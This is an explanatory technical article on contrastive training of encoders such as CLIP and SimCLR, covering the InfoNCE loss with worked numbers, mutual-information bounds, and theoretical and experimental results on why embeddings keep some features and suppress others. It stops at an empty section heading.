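# What Contrastive Training Keeps and What It Discards

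## How contrastive training works

Contrastive training teaches a neural network to turn an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a sound clip, into a list of numbers that a computer can compare with others. The training data consist of pairs that belong together, such as two versions of one photograph, a photograph and its caption, or a question and a passage that answers it. Training gradually adjusts the network so that the two members of a pair get similar lists and inputs from different pairs get dissimilar ones. The method scales to billions of examples because nobody has to label them by hand. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) calls it the dominant paradigm for visual representations that transfer between tasks, and much of today's text search also depends on it.

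The network is called the *encoder*, and the single vector it outputs for a whole input is the *embedding*, usually a few hundred to a few thousand numbers long. To compare two embeddings, one scales both to length 1 and takes their inner product. The result is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A search system ranks its results by this *similarity score*. The scaling also matters during training. Wang and Isola (2020) point out in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* that without it, a network could sharpen its predictions without limit just by making all its vectors longer.

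### Where the pairs come from

A *positive pair* is two inputs that belong together. The *negatives* are the other inputs in the same batch, the group of examples the network processes in one training step. The network is trained to distinguish an input's true partner from the negatives.

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a method that forms each positive pair from a single photograph. A program makes two copies of the photograph and randomly crops, recolours and blurs them. The copies of all other photographs in the batch are the negatives, so in a batch of 8,192 photographs, each positive pair has 16,382 negatives. The choice of distortions determines what the two copies have in common. Two crops of one photograph tend to share a colour distribution, so without the recolouring a network could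 match them by colour and learn little else (a case of *feature suppression*, discussed in its own section below).

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP's image encoder and text encoder together on 400 million images with accompanying text that they collected from the internet. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, so every image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones. The team at OpenAI had first tried a network that predicted the caption word by word. It learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a baseline that predicted only which words the caption contained. Replacing the baseline's prediction task with the contrastive one made learning another four times as efficient. The team therefore chose the easier problem of predicting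 which text as a whole goes with an image, "not the exact words of that text".

For text search, contrastive training pairs a query with a passage. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) trained on batches of 128 questions, each paired with a passage that contains the answer. For each question, the passages paired with the other 127 served as negatives. They also added one misleading passage per question, which shared many of the question's words but lacked the answer.

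Contrastive training assumes that the negatives in a batch are wrong, but nobody checks this. One image's caption may also fit another image, and Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) concede in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* that the assumption is "usually noisy and imperfect".

### The loss, worked by hand

The standard contrastive loss is InfoNCE, a name that van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, gave it. It is the cross-entropy for picking the true partner out of a set of candidates, that is, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right choice. (The same authors derived from it a lower bound on mutual information, a reading that the next section examines.) Take one input as the anchor. Write $s^+$ for its similarity to its partner and $s_1, \dots, s_K$ for its similarities to the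 $K$ negatives. In the form now usual, the loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{s_k/\tau}}$$

The number $\tau$ is the *temperature*. It sets how sharply the loss separates similarities that lie close together.

Suppose the anchor is a photograph of two dogs running on a beach, the batch contains four captions, and the temperature is 0.1. The similarity scores below are invented.

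| Caption | Similarity | Divided by 0.1 | Exponential | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dogs running on a beach (true partner) | 0.8 | 8 | 2,981.0 | 0.875 |
| A dog asleep on a sofa | 0.6 | 6 | 403.4 | 0.118 |
| A sailing boat at sea | 0.3 | 3 | 20.1 | 0.006 |
| A bowl of soup | 0.1 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.001 |

The exponentials add up to 3,407.2. The true partner's share is 2,981.0 / 3,407.2 = 0.875, and the loss is −log 0.875, or about 0.134. If all four captions had scored the same, each share would have been a quarter and the loss would have been log 4, or about 1.386. CLIP does this calculation in both directions, comparing each image with all the captions and each caption with all the images, and averages the two losses.

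The shares also determine how strongly the loss pushes each negative away. According to the derivatives in *Understanding InfoNCE* (Cheng, Wang and Zhang, 2025), the strength equals the negative's share divided by the temperature. Here the sleeping dog receives about 95 percent of the total push and the soup almost none. A lower temperature concentrates the push further on the most similar negatives. At 0.02, the value in *Giga-Embeddings* (2026), a recent family of text encoders, the same four similarities give a loss of 0.00005, so the model would learn almost nothing more from this batch. At a temperature of 1, the loss would be 1.07 and even the soup would have a share of 17 percent. CLIP starts at 0.07 and adjusts the temperature during training.

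SigLIP, the image–caption method of Zhai and colleagues, treats each combination of an image and a caption as a separate yes-or-no question about whether the two belong together, instead of making candidates compete. It multiplies their similarity by a learned scale, adds a learned bias and passes the result through a sigmoid function, so no score depends on what else is in the batch. SigLIP did better than training with competition when batches were small, but the gap closed as batches grew. The gains from larger batches levelled off with both losses, for SigLIP at around 32,000 pairs.

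### Alignment and uniformity

Writing out the logarithm splits InfoNCE into two parts:

$$L = -\frac{s^+}{\tau} + \log\Big(e^{s^+/\tau} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{s_k/\tau}\Big)$$

For the beach photograph, the loss is −8 + 8.134 = 0.134. The first term falls as the partners move closer together, which Wang and Isola call *alignment*. The second term, the logarithm of the sum, falls as the anchor moves away from the other inputs. Across a whole dataset, this spreads the embeddings over the sphere of unit vectors, which they call *uniformity*.

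Neither alignment nor uniformity is enough alone. An encoder that gave every input the same embedding would have perfect alignment but be useless, and its loss in the example would be log 4, no better than guessing. An encoder that scattered its inputs at random would be uniform but also useless, because partners would land far apart.

Wang and Isola proved that the split becomes exact in the limit. Let the number of negatives $M$ grow without bound and subtract $\log M$, and the loss for an encoder $f$ approaches

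$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[f(x)^{\top}f(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\big[e^{f(x^-)^{\top}f(x)/\tau}\big]\Big]$$

where $x$ and $y$ are partners and $x^-$ is a random input. The alignment term reaches its minimum only when partners have identical embeddings. The uniformity term reaches its minimum only when the embeddings cover the sphere evenly, provided that an encoder which does so exists. With a finite training set no encoder can manage both, because all the distorted copies of one photograph would have to share a single point. To make the tendency visible, Wang and Isola trained encoders with only two output dimensions, so that every photograph landed somewhere on a circle. The contrastive encoder spread its images more evenly than an encoder trained on labels, and kept partners close.

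The exact shape of the spread seems to matter little. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) replaced an even spread over the sphere with other targets, such as a cube or a normal distribution, and found small differences in the quality of the result once they put a deep enough extra network between the encoder and the loss. Current practice still enforces the spread. In *EmbeddingGemma 2*, Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026) describe an open encoder from Google whose training adds a separate penalty, the average squared inner product between the embeddings of unrelated inputs.

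### Pooling and linear probes

A transformer, the usual encoder architecture, splits a sentence into words or pieces of words, or an image into patches, and computes a vector for each. *Pooling* merges these vectors into one embedding. The simplest method is averaging. CLIP's text encoder instead takes the vector at the marker that ends the text, and some of its image encoders compute a weighted mixture of the positions. EmbeddingGemma 2 averages the vectors, then maps the average to 768 numbers, whether the input was a short phrase or a document of 8,192 tokens. Averaging ignores the order of the vectors, but each vector has already passed through layers that mix in its context, so the average can still preserve word order if encoding it helped reduce the training loss.

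To find out what an embedding contains, researchers train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes the frozen embeddings as input and predicts some property using a weighted sum and a threshold. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the embeddings contain information about that property. Chen and colleagues used a linear probe as their main test of SimCLR's embeddings. It classified 76.5 percent of ImageNet images correctly, as good as a standard network trained on the labels throughout.

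A failed probe is harder to interpret, because the information may still be in the embedding. Van den Oord and colleagues trained an encoder on recorded speech and probed it for which of 41 speech sounds was present at each moment. A linear probe was right 64.6 percent of the time. A probe with one more layer reached 72.5 percent, close to the 74.6 percent of a network trained on the task from the start, so a good part of what the linear probe missed was in the embedding, in a form that a weighted sum could not extract. The similarity score is even less flexible than a linear probe, since it has no weights to fit. A property is *present but unread* when a probe can recover it but the score does not use it.

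### Dual encoders and cross-encoders

CLIP is a *dual encoder*, which embeds two inputs separately and compares them only by their similarity score. A *cross-encoder* takes both inputs together, so every word of one can influence how the network processes every word of the other, and outputs a score for the pair.

*Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) compared how long a cross-encoder and a dual encoder take to find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences. The cross-encoder has to run on each of the 49,995,000 possible pairs, which took about 65 hours on a graphics processor of the time. The paper's dual encoder ran once per sentence, which took about five seconds in total, and the comparisons added a hundredth of a second.

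Dual encoders are faster than cross-encoders but can be less accurate. On a benchmark of sentence similarity, the cross-encoder's scores had a rank correlation of 88.3 (out of 100) with human ratings, against 85.4 for a dual encoder built on the same language model. With less training data, the two were level. The gap was wider, 57.2 against 50.7, when the sentences were arguments on a topic absent from training. Reimers and Gurevych attribute this to the fact that the cross-encoder can compare two sentences word by word, while the dual encoder must place each sentence in the vector space without seeing the other. They did not train with InfoNCE, so these results are evidence about the architecture, not the contrastive loss.

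Searching a large collection leaves little choice but to use a dual encoder. Karpukhin and colleagues cut the English Wikipedia into 21 million passages, embedded each one once and stored the vectors. Each new question then requires only one run of the encoder and a search for the largest inner products, for which fast methods exist. This works only if the similarity function can be computed from separate representations of the passage and the question. Many systems now combine dual encoders with cross-encoders. In *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026), a dual encoder fetches the top 100 candidates from a collection and a cross-encoder reorders them, so the cross-encoder cannot recover anything the dual encoder missed.

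### Encoders in use in 2026

The original CLIP is still used, mostly as a baseline. *PACE* (2026), for example, compares a new method with it and several of its descendants. The main model for images is SigLIP 2. Its training went through 40 billion image–text examples, according to *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026). Developers often use it to pass images to a language model, and its variants hold the top nine places in the ranking in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026).

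Language models can also process images without a contrastively trained encoder. *Let ViT Speak* (2026) reports that an encoder trained by generating text beat SigLIP 2 by two to nearly four points on average when each was connected to the same small language model, with the largest gains on reading documents. Google's Gemma 4 12B has no visual encoder and takes in pieces of the image directly.

Google offers Gemini Embedding 2 for search. Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (*Gemini Embedding 2*, 2026) trained it with an InfoNCE-type loss to embed text, images, audio and video in 3,072 numbers. Unlike CLIP, it can combine a photograph and a question into one embedding. It still compares a query with a stored item only through their finished embeddings, so in a search it works as a dual encoder. EmbeddingGemma 2 and Jina AI's *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* (2026) are smaller models that anyone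 can download. Both were trained partly with a contrastive loss and partly to reproduce the embeddings of a larger model, which for EmbeddingGemma 2 was Gemini Embedding 2.

All of this contrastive training requires the true partner to score higher than everything else in the batch. In the worked example, "two dogs running on a beach" had to score higher than captions about a sofa, a boat and a bowl of soup, so "dogs" and "beach" would have been enough. A *hard negative* differs from the true partner in one small respect. If "three dogs running on a beach" is added, with a similarity of 0.79, the loss rises from 0.134 to 0.717 and cannot fall far unless the embeddings record the number of dogs. But Peleg, Singh and Hein (2025) observe in *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* that ordinary batches rarely contain such captions. Which properties of an input,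 then, does this training force the embedding to record?

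## What the loss rewards and what it leaves undecided

Training moves an encoder towards a lower loss, so we can find out which properties an embedding must record by working out what the lowest possible loss requires. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "task component" for the choice of paired inputs, target and loss, which determines what information a representation has to preserve. For contrastive training, the mathematics firmly settles whether an embedding must record properties that paired inputs do not share, but it constrains shared properties much less.

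### The mutual-information bound

The mutual information of two quantities, written $I(X;Y)$, measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero when they are independent. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. Let $Z$ and $Z^+$ be the embeddings of two partners, $N$ the number of candidates (the true partner plus the negatives) and $L$ the average InfoNCE loss. Van den Oord and colleagues derived the following bound, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Incremental Information Entropy for Contrastive Learning*, restate:

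$$I(Z;Z^+) \ge \log N - L$$

Suppose the true partner is placed at random among the $N$ candidates. Without information about the anchor, a model can do no better than assign each candidate probability $1/N$, which gives a loss of $\log N$. The anchor's embedding can reduce the average loss only through the information it carries about the partner's embedding, so the reduction is at most $I(Z;Z^+)$. The loss therefore cannot fall below $\log N - I(Z;Z^+)$, which is the bound with its terms rearranged.

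In a batch of 1,024, $\log N$ is 6.93 nats, or 10 bits. If the average loss is 0.5, the embeddings of partners share at least 6.43 nats of information. Since the loss cannot be negative, this lower bound cannot exceed 6.93 nats at this batch size, even if the embeddings share more. For CLIP's batches of 32,768, the maximum is 10.40 nats, or 15 bits.

An encoder cannot add information about the partner that its input lacked, so $I(Z;Z^+)$ is at most $I(X;X^+)$, the mutual information of the inputs. The loss therefore cannot fall below $\log N - I(X;X^+)$, and only information that both inputs share lowers this limit. For example, encoding the scratches on a camera's lens does not help to match a photograph to its caption.

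The inequality between the loss and mutual information runs in one direction only, so Zhang and colleagues overstate the link when they describe minimising the loss as equivalent to maximising mutual information. An untrained network that gave every input a different embedding would preserve all the mutual information, but its loss could still be no better than guessing, because the loss falls only when the information is in a form that an inner product can use.

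It also helps to know what the ideal score would be. Lin and Mei (2025), in *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics*, show that if the score could be any function at all, this one would minimise InfoNCE:

$$S_\star(x,y) = \log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The fraction is the density ratio, which compares how often $x$ and $y$ occur together with how often they would under random pairing. *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2026) similarly describes CLIP as approximating the joint distribution of images and texts by reweighting random pairings. If changing a property of an image leaves the ratio the same for every caption, the ideal score does not depend on that property.

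Lin and Mei then measure the shared information missing from an encoder $f$'s embedding as $I(X;Y) - I(f(X);Y)$. With unlimited negatives, the missing information is at most the gap between the encoder's InfoNCE loss and the loss of the ideal score. For a batch of $K$ pairs, this bound is multiplied by $1 + C/K$, where $C$ grows polynomially with the largest density ratio in the data. Precise captions have large density ratios because they fit very few images. If a caption fits one image in a million, its ratio is a million, and at a batch size of 1,024 the factor can be so large that an encoder with a tiny gap could still be missing a good deal of the shared information.

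### What captions leave out

The information an image shares with its caption is whatever the caption conveys about the image. *SmartCLIP* (2025) gives the example of an image that contains a bear, a chair and a pen. One caption mentions the bear and the pen, and another mentions the bear and the chair. Neither describes the lighting, and nothing in the image determines the captions' syntax. Since either caption may be paired with the image, an image encoder lowers its loss by recording all three objects, but recording the lighting doesn't lower it further.

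Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) formalised this in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*. In their model, a caption can omit or misstate properties of the picture. If the picture shows a large black cat and the caption describes a red cat, the caption preserves the shape, omits the size and misstates the colour. They proved that the embeddings of an optimal pair of encoders depend only on properties that the captions neither omit nor misstate. Adding more captions that omit or misstate the same properties does not change this.

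They checked the result on simulated data with ten properties. When the properties were independent of one another, a small network trained on the embeddings predicted the ones in the "text" with an $R^2$ (the share of variance that a prediction explains) near 1, and the omitted ones with an $R^2$ near 0. When the properties were correlated, some of the omitted ones became partly predictable from the others. A probe may therefore succeed on a property that the encoder never recorded, because the embedding contains something correlated with it.

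Cai and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the proof. It replaces InfoNCE with a simpler loss, the distance between partners minus the entropy of the embeddings, and the two losses may have different minima. The density ratio suggests that InfoNCE still rewards recording details that captions sometimes get wrong. If captions get the cat's colour right more often than chance, the colour affects which captions are likely, so recording it lowers the loss slightly.

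Cai and colleagues counted mentions of 146 visual concepts in LAION-400M, a public collection of images and captions from the web. On average, a given colour appeared in 2.16 percent of captions and a given kind of object in 1.63 percent, but a given kind of photographic post-processing appeared in only 0.012 percent. Captions therefore mention some kinds of property more than a hundred times as often as others. Because the count ignores what the images contain, it does not show how often captions omit a colour that is plainly visible.

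### Content and style

For partners that are distorted copies of one photograph, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, divide the hidden causes of an image into *content* $c$, which the distortions never alter, and *style* $s$, which they may alter. An image is $x = f(c, s)$ and its partner is $\tilde{x} = f(c, \tilde{s})$. They study encoders $g$ that minimise

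$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde{x}) \rVert^2\big] - H(g(x))$$

where $H$ is entropy and plays the part of the uniformity term. Their theorem is that a smooth encoder with exactly as many outputs as there are content variables reaches the minimum only if $g(x) = h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$. The embedding then contains all of the content and none of the style, although $h$ may scramble the content thoroughly.

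The proof has two main steps. First, partners must have identical embeddings at the minimum. If the embedding depended on a style variable, that variable would sometimes change between partners and their embeddings would differ, so the embedding can depend only on content. Second, the entropy is highest when the embeddings fill the output space evenly. With five content variables and five outputs, a smooth encoder cannot do this if it ignores one of the variables or merges two, so it must keep all five.

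In a simulation with five content and five style variables, encoders trained with InfoNCE behaved as the theorem predicts. Content was recoverable with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98 in every setting. The $R^2$ for style was at most 0.07 when all the variables were independent, but rose to 0.80 when content partly caused style, because a predictor could then infer style from content.

*Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023) extended the theorem to images and texts, where each has its own encoder and some hidden causes affect only one of them. In experiments with rendered scenes and captions, the encoders mostly discarded factors that affected only the image, such as an object's rotation and the background colour, regardless of embedding size.

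Experimental results did not always match the theory. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also trained encoders on rendered images of seven kinds of object. When training used both small crops and colour distortion, a linear probe identified the kind of object perfectly, while almost no information about the background's hue remained. With small crops alone, the background's hue was perfectly recoverable, but the probe scored 0.14 on the kind of object, which is what guessing among seven would give. Neither cropping nor colour distortion changes the kind of object, so it was content in both cases and should have survived in both.

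### An optimal encoder that ignores a feature

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) showed in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that even perfect training can leave a feature out. In their model, an image has several independent features, such as colour, shape and texture. Each feature takes values on a unit sphere, all equally likely, and the embedding lies on a sphere of the same dimension. The distortions change none of the features, and the number of negatives is unlimited.

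They define an encoder as *suppressing* a feature if its embeddings have the same distribution whatever the feature's value, and as *distinguishing* a feature if inputs with different values of it never share an embedding. Their Proposition 1 is that for every feature, there is an encoder that suppresses it and another that distinguishes it, and both minimize the loss.

The proof constructs the two encoders. The first outputs only an image's colour. Partners have the same colour, so their embeddings coincide and alignment is perfect. All colours are equally likely, so the embeddings cover the sphere evenly and uniformity is perfect too. By Wang and Isola's theorem above, no encoder can achieve a lower loss. The second encoder outputs only the shape and has exactly the same loss, for the same reasons. Minimising the loss therefore doesn't determine whether an encoder suppresses shape or distinguishes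 it.

The proposition establishes only that both kinds of encoder are optimal. How likely training is to find one or the other is a question for experiments with competing features. The proposition does imply that training longer to lower the loss does not guarantee that the encoder will learn a missing feature.

Robinson and colleagues also state, in their Proposition 2, that when every candidate in a batch has the same value of some feature, every optimal encoder suppresses that feature. Hard negatives can therefore help an encoder learn some features while causing it to suppress others. If every caption in every batch described dogs on a beach, training would strongly reward the encoder for recording the number of dogs but would no longer reward it for distinguishing dogs from cats.

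### Why the two results are compatible

In von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem, an optimal encoder keeps all the content. Robinson and colleagues prove that an optimal encoder may drop shape, which counts as content because the distortions never alter it. The main difference between the two results is the size of the embedding space.

Suppose the content consists of three features, including colour and shape, and each is a point on an ordinary sphere. Each feature takes two numbers to specify, a latitude and a longitude, so the content takes six. In Robinson and colleagues' model, the embedding also lies on an ordinary sphere, so it has only two dimensions. Colour alone can fill them, and adding shape would mean giving up some of the colour information. Von Kügelgen and colleagues would give the encoder six outputs. An encoder that used only colour would then cover a two-dimensional sheet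 in a six-dimensional space. Its entropy would be far below the maximum, so it would score worse than an encoder that recorded all three features.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues varied the number of encoder outputs in their simulation. With fewer outputs than content variables, the encoder learned a mixture of the content. When it had more outputs than the content required, it used the spare ones to encode some of the style, since that raised the entropy.

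Smoothness matters too. Von Kügelgen and colleagues consider only smooth encoders, while Robinson and colleagues allow practically any function. Without the smoothness restriction, even an encoder with six outputs could discard content. It could distribute the decimal digits of a single content variable among the six outputs, filling the output space evenly while ignoring everything else. The loss allows such a function, although a network is unlikely to learn it because its outputs change so abruptly.

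Lin and Mei's guarantee also still holds, because it concerns a different minimum. Robinson and colleagues' encoders reach the lowest loss possible for inner products of unit vectors at a fixed temperature. Their partners match exactly, so the density ratio has no upper limit, but an inner product divided by the temperature can never exceed $1/\tau$. The colour encoder reaches the lowest loss possible under these constraints and still falls far short of the ideal score, so it can lack much of the shared information.

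It is unclear which case describes a real encoder. An embedding with 512 or 3,072 numbers has far more room than the toy sphere, but nobody knows how many numbers it takes to specify the content of an ordinary photograph. A finite batch also weakens the pressure to use the available room, as the calculation at the end of this section shows.

### The diversity condition

Even a property that the embedding records may have little effect on the similarity score. In *The Loss Is Not Enough*, Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) asked when the distances between embeddings match the distances between the hidden causes of the inputs. Their answer depends on a *diversity condition*, which requires that the sampling of partners can reach every region of the hidden space in which inputs occur, starting from almost any anchor. Every hidden property must therefore be free to vary between partners,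 even if large changes are rare.

They proved that if the hidden causes are spread evenly over a sphere and partners cluster around the anchor in a bell-shaped pattern, an optimal encoder reproduces the hidden space up to a rotation or reflection, preserving all distances. In practice the condition on partners usually fails, because distortions leave untouched some properties of a photograph, which von Kügelgen and colleagues call content.

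When the condition fails, a distorted copy of the hidden space can have a strictly lower loss than any faithful one. If the hidden causes are $(u, v)$, where partners always agree on $u$ but may differ on $v$, one such distortion multiplies $v$ by a number slightly below 1 and rescales the whole vector to length 1. For example, the partners (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8) agree only on their first number and have a similarity of 0.36. Shrinking the other two numbers by a tenth and rescaling raises the similarity to 0.41, so alignment improves. The embeddings also become less evenly spread, but for a small distortion this raises the loss much less than the better alignment lowers it.

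The distortion destroys no information, since anyone who knew the factor could undo it, but it gives $v$ less weight in the similarity score. This is one way a property can be present in an embedding but have little or no effect on the score. Something similar plausibly happens to properties that captions mention only occasionally, because an image and its caption will often not match on them.

Zaliaduonis and colleagues tested the theory with points on a sphere, which they passed through five functions to produce the observations. When the condition held, a plain network recovered the hidden points with a linear $R^2$ of at least 0.99 for all five. When they held one coordinate fixed between partners, $R^2$ fell to between 0.05 and 0.25 for four of the functions and to 0.72 for the fifth. Because the measure is linear, a low value may mean only that the encoder has distorted the space nonlinearly.

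They tried two remedies. The first was a corrected loss whose negatives share the anchor's fixed coordinate, which brought the $R^2$ to between 0.60 and 0.65. Faithful encoders minimise this corrected loss, but other encoders may too. The second remedy kept the ordinary loss but used a network designed to invert the function, which gave an $R^2$ of at least 0.88 for the four functions where this was possible. When several encoders minimised the loss, the architecture largely determined which one was learned. Developers of real encoders cannot copy the second remedy directly, because nobody has a formula for how the world produces photographs.

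### A batch of 1,024

The theorems above assume unlimited negatives or an idealised entropy term. A rough calculation shows how much information an encoder has to keep to do well on an ordinary batch.

Suppose that the objects a caption names amount to a code of $b$ bits, with all codes equally likely, and that the encoders record only this code. In a batch of 1,024 images and captions, about $1{,}023/2^b$ of the negatives for any anchor have the same code as the true partner. The encoders cannot tell these captions from the right one, so they all get the same score. If $m$ negatives match and the temperature is low enough that the other captions contribute negligibly to the softmax, the loss for that anchor is $\ln(1+m)$. The table gives the average loss for this batch and for one of CLIP's size.

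| Bits of object content | Matching negatives in a batch of 1,024 | Average loss, batch of 1,024 | Average loss, batch of 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 | 6.93 | 10.40 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.48 | 6.93 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.57 | 3.48 |
| 15 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.0007 | 0.02 |

Twenty bits of information are enough to bring the loss close to zero. That is not much, since two objects, each from a list of a thousand equally common kinds, supply about 19. Enlarging the batch helps only slowly, because each doubling offsets only one more bit.

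For the caption "a dog chasing a cat", the encoder could use one more bit to record which animal is chasing which. How much that bit lowers the loss depends on what the encoder already records. With 10 bits of object content in a batch of 1,024, an extra bit would halve the number of matching negatives and lower the loss from 0.57 to 0.31. With 20 bits, it would lower the loss by only about 0.0003. The relation is equally visible in the image in both cases, but with 20 bits the object content already rules out nearly all the negatives.

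Ignoring the relation does increase the loss if the batch also contains "a cat chasing a dog". An encoder that ignores it gives both captions the same score, so the true partner gets a probability of one half and the loss for that anchor is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. That is a strong reason to learn the relation for that one anchor. But if such a caption turns up for only one anchor in a hundred, ignoring the relation adds only 0.007 nats to the average loss, a thousandth of the 6.93 nats that an encoder can remove by recording the objects.

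Real captions are less regular than these codes. Some scenes are so common that many captions in a batch share their main objects, and recording further detail then lowers the loss. But any detail that separates the captions will lower it, and a third object, a place name or a colour will often work as well as the relation. A second caption that fits the anchor equally well by chance also adds the same 0.69 nats whatever the encoder records, so a few such matches in every hundred anchors would add more to the loss than ignoring the relation does.

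Recording who is chasing whom barely lowers an encoder's loss, though it does not raise the loss either if the captions state the relation and the embedding has room for it. Developers can increase the benefit by adding captions with the roles reversed to the batch, as some training runs have done. Without such captions, whether the embedding captures the relation depends mostly on the architecture and on which features the network learns first.

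## How easy features crowd out harder ones

Two copies of a photograph usually share more features than an encoder needs to match them. *Feature suppression* means learning some of these features and ignoring others that would also help. Robinson and colleagues proved that an encoder can do this and still minimize the loss, but their proof does not show which features a network will learn in practice.

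Once a quickly learned feature separates the partner from the negatives, features that take longer to learn get little training signal. InfoNCE pulls the partner's embedding towards the anchor with a strength of one minus the partner's share, divided by the temperature. With the beach example's share of 0.875 and temperature of 0.1, the strength is 1.25. If the encoder gets better at recognising beaches and the share rises to 0.99, the strength drops to 0.1, even if the embedding still does not record the number of dogs.

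Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Dropout*, used a linear model to analyse how easy features crowd out harder ones. Each feature has its own output in the embedding, so the embedding has room for all of them. Each also has its own noise level, which determines how closely partners agree on it. They showed that learning one feature quickly can still suppress the others, and that adding noise to the easiest feature can speed up learning of the rest.

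### Large digits and random bits

In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen and colleagues placed two handwritten digits on a canvas 112 pixels wide. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranged from 20 to 80. They trained encoders with SimCLR on random crops of these images, then fitted linear probes to recognise a single digit of each size. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the small digit.

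| Width of the other digit | 20 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | 98.7 | 87.5 | 24.9 | 20.3 |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | 97.8 | 96.5 | 88.5 | 39.9 |
| Trained on labels | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| Untrained network | 16.5 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.5 |

Accuracy on the other digit stayed above 97 percent in every SimCLR run. The encoder failed to learn the small digit only when the other digit was much larger. Random crops often miss a small digit, but they cannot fully explain this failure, because the encoder learned 20-pixel digits well when both were that size. Crowding does not explain it either, since accuracy was still 98.9 percent in a separate test with eight digits of equal size on the canvas.

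In *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call a feature suppressed if no weighted sum of the embedding's numbers reproduces it exactly, though they note that the embedding may still contain it. Robinson and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which no probe of any kind could recover a suppressed feature. The digit experiment shows suppression only in the first, weaker sense.

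Chen and colleagues also pasted handwritten digits onto ImageNet photographs. As they used more distinct digits in training, a probe became better at recognising the digits and worse at recognising the objects in the photographs. A network trained on the object labels was almost unaffected.

Their third test added a feature with no visual content. In addition to its red, green and blue values, each pixel received a few binary values encoding a random integer, which was the same across the whole image and in both distorted copies. A few such bits were enough to ruin the probe's accuracy on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, fewer than 15 bits made the encoder ignore the picture completely. Changing the contrastive loss or the batch size did not prevent this, nor did keeping a memory of earlier negatives.

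The calculation at the end of the previous section suggests why. Once the encoder has learned 15 random bits, learning everything in the picture can lower the loss by only another 0.02 in a batch of 1,024. Restoring the incentive to learn the picture would require doubling the batch size for every added bit. Chen and colleagues found the same exponential relation when they trained networks on images of only random bits, using only the uniformity term of the loss. They estimated that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion images.

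The random bits barely affected a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from it. The random integer does not help the network reconstruct a handwritten digit, so it still had to encode the picture.

### Simplicity bias

If many encoders reach the lowest loss, the training algorithm determines which one is learned. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) attribute the choice to *simplicity bias*, the tendency of gradient descent to find simple solutions. They studied a linear encoder and artificial data in which some features vary more than others. For example, one feature might separate dogs from cats, while another separates grass from forest in the background.

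Suppose the embedding has too few dimensions for all the features, and enough other features vary more than the class feature (dog or cat) to fill it. Xue and colleagues proved that some optimal encoders still record the class, but the one with the smallest weights, their measure of simplicity, ignores it. In simulations, as this result predicts, encoders trained by gradient descent lost the class feature at about the point where a competing feature began to vary more. When the two varied equally, the encoder could learn either.

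The theorem uses a loss related to InfoNCE but easier to analyse, and it does not prove that gradient descent finds the smallest weights. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still disagree about which kind of simplicity gradient descent favours in problems of this type.

The theory implies that a larger embedding should help. Xue and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with one random bit added. Increasing the network's width setting from 4 to 128, which also enlarged the embedding, raised accuracy from 11.7 to 38.5 percent. A wider network can also compute more complicated functions, so the larger embedding may not explain the whole gain.

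A larger embedding does not always help. A second theorem covers the case where nearly every image has a unique irrelevant feature, and the distortions preserve that feature but perturb the class. The simplest optimal encoder then ignores the class, however large the embedding is. Consistent with this, enlarging the embedding did not solve the problem for an encoder trained on handwritten digits with 15 random bits. Distortions that disrupted the irrelevant feature would solve it, just as SimCLR's recolouring disrupts colour.

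### Trading colour for shape

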